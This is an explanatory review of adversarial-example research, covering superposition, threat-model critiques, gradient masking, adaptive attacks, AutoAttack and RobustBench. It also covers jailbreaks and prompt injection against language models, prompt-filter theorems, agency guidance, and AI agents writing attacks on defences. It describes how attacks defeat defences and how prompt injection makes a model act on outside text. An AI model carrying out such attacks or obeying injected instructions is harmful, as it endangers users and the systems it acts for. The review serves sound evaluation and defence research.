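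Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose that a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and an attacker activates each of the 50 by 0.1. The interference adds up to 0.5, whereas random activations of the same size would typically produce 0.07. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the overlap usually does little harm.

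Gorton and Lewis could control the amount of superposition in small models that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition made these models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced it. For real image classifiers they had only indirect evidence. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activity with a small number of active features, and found that these worked better on adversarially trained networks. In the last block of an ordinary network, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot control superposition in real networks, so how much it contributes to those networks' vulnerability is unknown.

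If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a robust network has to store fewer features in the same space, a trade-off Gorton and Lewis call "unavoidable". But this applies to a network of a given size, and a larger one could have room to keep its features apart, in line with Bubeck and Sellke's law. The relabelling experiment does not settle which account is right, because Gorton and Lewis can explain it too. They say that attacks activate interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can learn from.

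Neither account implies that a robust classifier is impossible for ordinary images and small norm balls. If the fragile patterns are in the data, a robust classifier would be less accurate, and if the features are crowded, it would have to be larger. The impossibility theorems are strongest against a defence that must work for every task and distribution, since theorists can construct tasks on which it must fail.

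## The case that small perturbations are the wrong target

Robust optimisation, certificates and most of the impossibility theorems assume an attacker who starts from an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted well over fifty defence papers that made this assumption, but they could not find one convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers had to keep their changes invisible.

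### What real attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how freely they can choose an input.

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input, with changes that nobody could notice | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
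| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks genuine to a person | disguising a banned visitor from a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries the required content or function | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch an illegal stream want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border, even though either is a large change in any norm. A spammer can write a message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Some attackers do benefit from subtlety, because an unnoticed attack can continue for longer. But they can still try a visible change if an invisible one fails.

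Papers on defences often describe an attacker who makes small changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of these cars already have to deal with missing signs. Malware is a real security problem, but malware writers have no reason to alter only a few features of a random malicious file. They can rewrite or encrypt the whole program as long as it still works.

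In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, against 4.8% for the same network with ordinary training, so the attacker would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

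Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with the others on this point. He argues in a separate passage that, for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that small perturbations produce errors very reliably. How much clean accuracy to give up then depends on how often attacks occur. On Mądry and colleagues' figures, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 16% of the inputs. This assumes that all errors matter equally and that the attackers use small perturbations.

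### Stripes that mislead stereo cameras

A finding from September 2026 shows how different a practical attack can be from a small perturbation. Many vehicles, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. The system matches each point in one image to the same point in the other and measures the shift between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones.

Suppose the cameras are 0.12 m apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The distance in metres is 1,000 × 0.12 divided by the shift in pixels, so an object 12 m away shifts by 10 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 15 pixels matches just as well, and the system may put the object at 8 m.

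The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated patterns misled several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. A system behind the car judged part of it to be close enough to trigger braking, when it was actually farther away. A small patch of pattern can cause this kind of error, and so can a striped fence, with no attacker involved.

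Anyone could see the striped pattern. Turning a black pixel white changes its value far more than the usual ℓ∞ ball allows, so a certificate for that ball would not cover this attack. Algorithms that involve no learning have the same weakness, because the two images are consistent with several distances within the striped area.

To deal with this cause directly, the researchers changed the conventional algorithms to recognise repetition and avoid choosing a false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to repeated patterns. They tested the changes in simulation and on a real vehicle. These defences are far from universal, but they address a failure that can happen on an ordinary road.

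### One radius can be too small and too large

Enlarging the norm ball until it covers realistic attacks does not always work. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ ball, against an attacker who could change only background pixels, meaning those more than two steps from a bright part of the digit, but by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. A norm ball large enough to contain these changes would also contain images of other digits, so no choice of ε could have solved the problem.

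Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study the errors that a large perturbation ball causes in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They use the term "excessive invariance" for cases where a model keeps its prediction even though an allowed change has altered the true label, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label, and suppose that some larger change keeps the label the same. Robustness within a radius smaller than ε* gives no protection against the larger, harmless change. A model that is robust to every change within a radius larger than ε* must mislabel the nearest image of another class. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19. Random noise of the same length is barely visible, but a model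 that is robust to every change of that length also has to label the pineapple a goldfinch.

A better measure of distance would avoid this if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But anyone with such a measure could store one labelled example of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest example, and that label would always be correct. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

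They tested how often allowed changes alter the true label on MNIST. A program altered 100 test digits, each using a similar training digit from another class, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.4, 37% of the automated changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. The team then ran all these images through a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this radius. The network agreed with people on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were valid because the network's predictions had stayed constant, but the correct labels had often changed.

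A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since it allows an attacker to turn black and white into two similar greys. But even at ε = 0.3, the usual setting for MNIST, 21% of the automated changes succeeded in altering the label people gave. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on those digits, and each change would count as an error under the usual definition of robust accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be at most about 79%, while Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% for their network under attack. A PGD-trained network agreed with people on none of the successfully altered digits, while an ordinary network agreed on a third of them. A high score on this benchmark can partly reflect a network giving the same answer after the digit has really changed.

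Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem partly to the data. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the dataset contains few images close to the true boundary between two digits. Features that do not define a digit can therefore predict it well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't destroy this clue. Adding small rotations and shifts during training reduced the problem, but networks trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

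The evidence is weaker for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, but nothing comparable at the usual 8/255. The ball is more likely to be too small than too large at 8/255. They expect the conflict to appear in photographs once networks can withstand larger changes. On MNIST, even networks trained with ε below 0.1 were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that altered an image's correct label.

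### Language models have no perturbation set

A large language model (LLM) continues a text, and developers want it to avoid certain outputs whatever text it is given. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce content its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the model treats text from an outside source, such as a web page, as an instruction.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that research on attacks against language models is in a worse position than research on attacks against image classifiers. They retitled the 2026 version *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of the co-authors, Carlini and Tramèr, have spent years testing defences for image classifiers.

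The argument begins with the difficulty of defining the problem. For images, a norm ball is a rough way to exclude changes that alter the right answer. But for a language model, a forbidden output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt to stay close to, and an attacker may write anything. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, and non-experts often cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

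The problem is also harder to solve. PGD needs a loss to maximise and inputs that it can change gradually, but text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), and gradients are a poor guide to which token to change. Adversarial training therefore mainly covers known attacks, and nothing can be certified without a perturbation set. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

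Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, though this may be changing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by trial and error, that found strategies the company's human testers had missed. Better automated attacks would make testing more reliable, but they would not define the set of inputs a defence has to withstand.

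Defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a second LLM to classify outputs as harmful or harmless. If the defence filters outputs with a similar model, both models may miss the same harmful outputs, which would give the defence an almost perfect score. Testers also have to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, but there is no fixed list of tasks for measuring it. Companies update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Prompt injection is easier to score because a tester can check, for example, whether the model sent an email the user didn't ask for, but this requires a realistic simulation of the model's tools.

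### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on defences that does not need a perturbation set. They consider a filter D that rewrites every prompt before the model receives it. A function f scores how harmful the model's response to a prompt would be, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The filter may have three desirable properties:

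- It is continuous if small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version.
- It is utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete if every rewritten prompt is safe.

The theorem is that no filter has all three if f is continuous, some prompts score below τ and others above it, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece).

The proof is easy to follow when prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the filter is not complete. In any connected space, safe prompts come arbitrarily close to the boundary in the same way.

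Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, so the open question is what the theorem applies to. The basic result is narrow even where its assumptions hold. In the example, a filter that replaces every number above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous and leaves all safe prompts unchanged. It fails only because the theorem counts a score exactly at the threshold as unsafe. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is harmless if the developer sets τ slightly below the level at which responses do real harm.

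A stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay clearly above the threshold, but only if

G > ℓ(K + 1).

Here G is how steeply the score rises at the boundary, K is the filter's Lipschitz constant, and ℓ is the largest change in score the filter causes per unit of distance it moves a prompt. A filter that moves prompts in the direction that lowers the score fastest does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not rule it out.

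Bhatt and colleagues tested the theorem on a grid of 82 scored points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 66 of them unsafe. They needed a filter that met the theorem's condition but still changed prompts, so they used one that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of fastest improvement. The theorem predicted that three points would stay unsafe, and they did. Filters that could jump far enough to reach a safe point left no points unsafe. Such jumps are discontinuous, so the theorem does not rule them out.

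The assumptions fit text poorly. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, and no prompt lies between two sequences that differ by a single token. If every prompt is an isolated point, every filter is continuous but the space is not connected, so the theorem does not apply. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample with one safe prompt and one unsafe prompt. A filter that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties, and the same method works for any number of prompts.

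They answer that the scores of any finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem holds. But the point where the filter then fails may lie between real prompts, so no attacker could type it. They also prove that, on a finite set, a complete, utility-preserving filter must send at least two prompts to the same output. This is just what happens when a filter replaces an unsafe prompt with a safe one that it would leave unchanged. The main practical consequence is that any attack detector has to run on the prompt before the filter changes it.

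The theorem also doesn't cover safety training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output, human review or classifiers that reject prompts outright. Its filter can use the exact score of every prompt, so the theorem doesn't address the practical difficulty of working out which prompts are dangerous.

### What developers and cyber agencies say

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, gives a simpler reason to doubt that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. Its author, David C, is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, a database runs text from a visitor as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data. Current LLMs have no such separation, because they predict the next token from all the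 text they receive. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later about the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. It wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees are difficult to give. The company trains the agent against newly discovered attacks and adds safeguards around it to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

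These are expert judgements about current systems and do not prove that prevention is impossible. David C's argument would be much weaker for a model designed to keep instructions and data apart. Until such a model exists, David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do. An LLM that reads emails from strangers, for example, should have no more access to tools than a stranger would. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong choice for the task.

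Official guidance in 2026 also focused on limiting the damage. Six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), according to New Zealand's cyber security centre. When the Australian centre announced the guidance that May, it told organisations to introduce AI agents gradually and only for low-risk tasks, with strict limits on access, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

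### How defenders of the field reply

Supporters of research on small perturbations can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that robustness to small perturbations is a necessary first test. A model that withstands every content-preserving change must also withstand the small ones, so failing on small changes is enough to refute a claim of broader robustness. This argument requires a radius too small for any perturbation within it to change the true label, and ε = 0.3 on MNIST is too large. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of broader robustness, as the background attack demonstrated.

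Goodfellow, who helped introduce the norm ball, meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues object that the best solutions mostly optimise the toy measure directly. Rando and colleagues still recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on precisely defined problems of this kind. They see little hope of solving vaguer problems if the field cannot solve well-defined ones.

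Some researchers argue that language models could be easier to protect than image classifiers in one respect, because they only have to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, in all circumstances. An image classifier has to get every case right, since the label "guacamole" is correct for guacamole but wrong for a cat. Rando and colleagues respond that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define what a model must never output and to test that it doesn't. The argument is also much weaker for prompt injection, because a developer cannot simply forbid an action like sending an email, which is right when the user asks for it and wrong when the instruction comes from a web page.

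Another reply is that several imperfect safeguards may together make failures rare enough. If three independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. But an attacker looks for inputs that defeat all the checks at once, and checks built on similar models may miss the same attacks. An attacker can also keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 63%. These safeguards therefore work best when the defender can also detect failed attempts and block the person making them.

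Rando and colleagues accept that layered defences protect users from harmful content, and that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases. But they see little improvement in the worst case, and warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Limits on access are easier to check because they do not depend on how the model responds. If the surrounding software gives an agent no way to send money, no prompt can make it do so, but the agent also cannot pay a bill when its user asks.

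## Whether robustness measured by attacks can be trusted

Most published robustness figures are only upper bounds, and how far they exceed the true robustness depends on how well the testers searched for adversarial examples. Researchers have repeatedly retested published defences with better attacks, showing how much the first figures overstated robustness.

### Nine defences from one conference

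Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no certificates. Their attacks stayed within the perturbation set each paper had specified. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

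The table compares some of the original claims with the new results, all at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255).

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes pixel values in coarse steps | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
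| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with a similar one from a generative model. The attack on it succeeded for 45% of digits.

Both defences without masking used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 47%, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce it below the figure its designers had claimed. A network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept only 30%. Its designers had trained it against an attack too weak to find its adversarial examples, so it never learned to resist them.

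### How masked gradients give a false reading

PGD and similar attacks need a gradient that points towards higher loss. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can prevent an attack from getting this gradient.

A defence may contain a step that is not smooth, such as thermometer encoding. With ten levels, this encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a one for each threshold the value exceeds. The code for 0.68 is the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But the attacker is allowed to move the pixel from 0.68 to 0.711, which adds a seventh one. Athalye and colleagues got round the zero gradient by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Each step is slightly inaccurate, but after enough steps the attack still finds an adversarial example.

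Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image differently each time, so the gradient keeps changing. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign only 54% of the time, while an average of 100 has it 84% of the time. Averaging over many random choices reduced the resizing defence's accuracy to zero, although the paper that proposed the defence had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible".

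Some defences clean up each image before classifying it, using a long calculation that acts like a very deep network. If each of 200 steps halves the gradient, less than one part in 10^60 of it reaches the pixels, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. When the clean-up changes the image only slightly, an attacker can compute the gradient as if the clean-up did nothing.

Masking can also happen by accident, as Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Suppose a network gives two labels scores of 5 and 3, which makes the first label's probability 0.88. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no predictions, but the second label's probability falls to about 10^−87. A computer rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero too. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy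 was 79.7% under a version of PGD that used this loss, but 41.2% under a version whose loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

Masked gradients often leave signs in the test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search got stuck.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one that has it.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.
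- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

The thermometer encoding paper had itself reported the second sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network, which should have been stronger, lowered it only to 80%. Athalye and colleagues warn that masking does not always produce these signs, so a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

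### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team, which included Mądry, chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They reported all thirteen results, so they did not select the failures afterwards. The designers of twelve defences accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

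One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image switches many units on or off, which its designers intended to spoil gradients. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after combining it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near an image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which revealed the overall slope, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

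Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how much the model's scores changed. It worked on existing attacks because the images they produce are unusual in one of two ways. PGD pushes images far past the decision boundary, which makes the model abnormally confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change stop so close to the boundary that noise easily reverses the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector was supposed to catch 71.4% of attacks, but it caught at most 17% of these, and none after the attack was refined once more.

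Breaking the thirteen defences required no new techniques. Many of the original testers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without working out what would defeat their own. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Combining defences doesn't avoid the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of weak defences and found them not much harder to defeat than their parts.

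### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein thought that many testers were simply choosing poor settings for their attacks. They built AutoAttack, which needs no adjustment by the user. It runs four attacks in turn, and each one targets the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. A version of PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and then restarts from the best point so far. It maximises cross-entropy.
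2. The same search uses a loss based on ratios of differences between scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong labels, one after another.
3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The variety is important because three of the four attacks fail badly on some models. In its worst case, the first attack left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the most effective of the four did on the same model. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and 12 for the second attack.

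Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, the original testers had restarted PGD 180 times, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their result with much less computation. Accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

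Plain adversarial training lost much less accuracy. The reported accuracy of the networks released by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST. TRADES lost 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

### RobustBench and its rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard with strict entry rules. A model's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the designs that most often mask gradients. Entrants must also publish a paper and share the trained model.

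The rules make the rankings more reliable, but the leaderboard does not show whether an excluded defence works. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and plan to relax the rules if someone finds a reliable test for the excluded types. Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard partly because the rules exclude many competing defences.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an admissible model. It lowered the accuracy of a network with k-winners-take-all from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack therefore now gives a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues also publish any lower accuracy that outside researchers find.

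The deeper criticism is that AutoAttack is a fixed test, so designers can adapt a defence to it, deliberately or by keeping whichever version scores best. Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART*, a survey by Talluri (2026), collects later findings against it. One newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models by correcting for cases where one part of the loss overwhelms another. Other researchers found that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean inputs, lost its apparent robustness once testers computed its gradients and sampled its randomness correctly.

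### A defence that passed AutoAttack

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed more promising than most. It makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise to them, and reads a prediction from many layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by ranking the layers' adjusted scores for each label and using one near the top, such as the third highest, so that a few fooled layers cannot decide the result. The paper reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

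There was also evidence beyond the scores. When an attacker could change a blank image without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, the result had cat-like features. This often happens with robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its public code because the strongest versions were not available. They first checked for masking, starting with a plot of the loss around an image, which was full of spikes. They then replaced the network's last layer with one that guaranteed every image had an adversarial example nearby, and reran the original attack. It succeeded only 60% of the time, whereas a sound attack should have succeeded on every image.

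They then built a stronger attack in stages, each of which kept the improvements of the one before.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
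| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The figures were 10.9% and 13.6% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a second team's succeeded. They come from 100 test images, so the true value for CIFAR-10 could be between about 6% and 19%, but chance cannot explain a fall from 62%.

The attackers also made a serious mistake in their first version, which reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that each round of the attack limited the change from the previous round's altered image instead of from the original. The total change could therefore grow by 8/255 per round, up to 160/255 after 20 rounds. The attackers admitted the error and corrected their results. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

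Fort says that a stronger version, which combines 54 layers, keeps more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited adaptive attack. This preliminary figure is for a different model, so it does not contradict the 13.6%, and it is still less than half of the original 48%.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack is an error. A lecture audience saw two altered pictures with a short list of possible labels and, like the model, mostly mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two pictures are very little evidence, and a short list makes such mistakes easier. But if they were common, 8/255 would be too large a radius for such pictures, as 0.3 is for some MNIST digits. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked like the new class.

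### Attacks written by AI agents

Every defence needs its own adaptive attack, and few researchers have time to write one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can write these attacks. It contains 51 implementations of real defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it at least halves the model's accuracy.

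An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only about 13% of the real defences. The paper gives the number of real defences broken as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises (54%) and 11 real defences (about 21%). Both models are several generations behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what an agent could do now.

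The agents mostly struggled with the code. Carlini and colleagues divided the task into steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form. It computed gradients for 22, completed a useful one-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. People have similar trouble. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with published code but could get only 46 working, so most of the published claims are hard to retest.

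An agent that could reliably write such attacks would make testing cheaper, since attempts in this benchmark cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. It would also be evidence against the view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Canaries and attacks with guarantees

Ordinary tests measure average performance on a fixed set of images. Jung and Szyller look for the weakest cases by planting "canaries" in the training data, an idea from privacy research. They select images that a reference model places close to a decision boundary, 1% of the training set, and replace each label with the most likely wrong one. They then train a new model with the defence, check which wrong labels it has learned, and use PGD to see whether a permitted change to the image restores the original label.

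With Mądry and colleagues' training method on CIFAR-10, the attack restored the labels of 91% of the learned canaries, while an ordinary attack changed the label of only 37% of correctly classified test images. With TRADES, the attack restored 64% of the canaries' labels, although the two methods had similar robust accuracy (49.8% for TRADES and 51.3% for Mądry and colleagues' method). The audit can therefore reveal differences that robust accuracy does not show. When Jung and Szyller applied the audit to two certified defences, they restored no label within a certified radius.

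The canaries were chosen for their closeness to a boundary and had false labels, so the 91% does not mean that ordinary tests miss most errors. Pushing the model back to a true label should be easier than pushing it away from one, because the model has learned from all the similar, correctly labelled images. The audit also requires training a new model, so it tests a training method rather than the network already in use.

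Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, try to guarantee that an attack will succeed when the attacker can only send images to the target model and see its outputs. In each round, the attacker trains a small stand-in network to copy those outputs, finds an adversarial example for the stand-in, and tries it on the target. If the example fails, the attacker adds it to the stand-in's training data with the target's output and searches a smaller region around it in the next round.

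After a failure, the stand-in learns to give that image the correct label with a safety margin m. If its scores have a Lipschitz constant of γ, it cannot give a wrong label anywhere closer than m/γ. The search region shrinks by a factor t each round, so it must eventually become smaller than that. Starting from a radius δ, this happens after about

ln(m/(δγ)) / ln t

rounds. With t = 0.99 and m/(δγ) = 0.01, that is 459 rounds.

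The theorem assumes that the attacker can fool the stand-in in every round. This becomes impossible once the region is small enough, so by then either the target has been fooled or the assumption has failed. If the target is robust, no attack can fool it, so the assumption must fail. Running out of rounds therefore does not show whether the target is robust or the stand-in was hard to fool.

Chistyakova and Pautov tested the attack only on undefended networks. It fooled them on all 100 images in each test, but the average ℓ∞ change ranged from 0.05 to 0.165, above the usual limit of 8/255 (0.031). How well the attack works against adversarially trained models within that limit is an open question.

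### What the failures imply for adversarial training

In the two studies of nine and thirteen defences, 20 of the 22 were much weaker than reported. The other two both used adversarial training. If a new defence of a different kind reports high accuracy under attack, readers should therefore presume it is weak until independent attackers have tried to break it. This applies even if the defence is combined with adversarial training, as thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all were, since both were among the 20.

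Plain PGD training has held up much better against new attacks. Researchers have long tested them on Mądry and colleagues' networks, and by 2021 the best attack on the public leaderboard for their CIFAR-10 network was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best. For the three top models on RobustBench then, adding another strong attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. The CIFAR-10 network also lacks an important sign of gradient masking, which is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it 53.1% accurate, while the best gradient attack left it 44.3% accurate.

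Although many defences were tested, luck is an unlikely explanation for adversarial training's survival, because Athalye and colleagues had already singled it out in 2018 and it held up in later tests by other people. However, these attacks all search in similar ways, so they could all miss the isolated maxima that Mądry and colleagues were unable to rule out. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about what similar attackers can achieve, but much weaker evidence about true robust accuracy.

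A proof can bound how much attacks overestimate a particular network's robustness. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with AutoAttack, which left it 93.96% accurate at ε = 0.3. A verifier proved that its true robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so the attacks had missed errors on at most 0.64% of the digits. But the network's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, MNIST is an easy dataset, and exact verification is still too slow for large networks trained with PGD.

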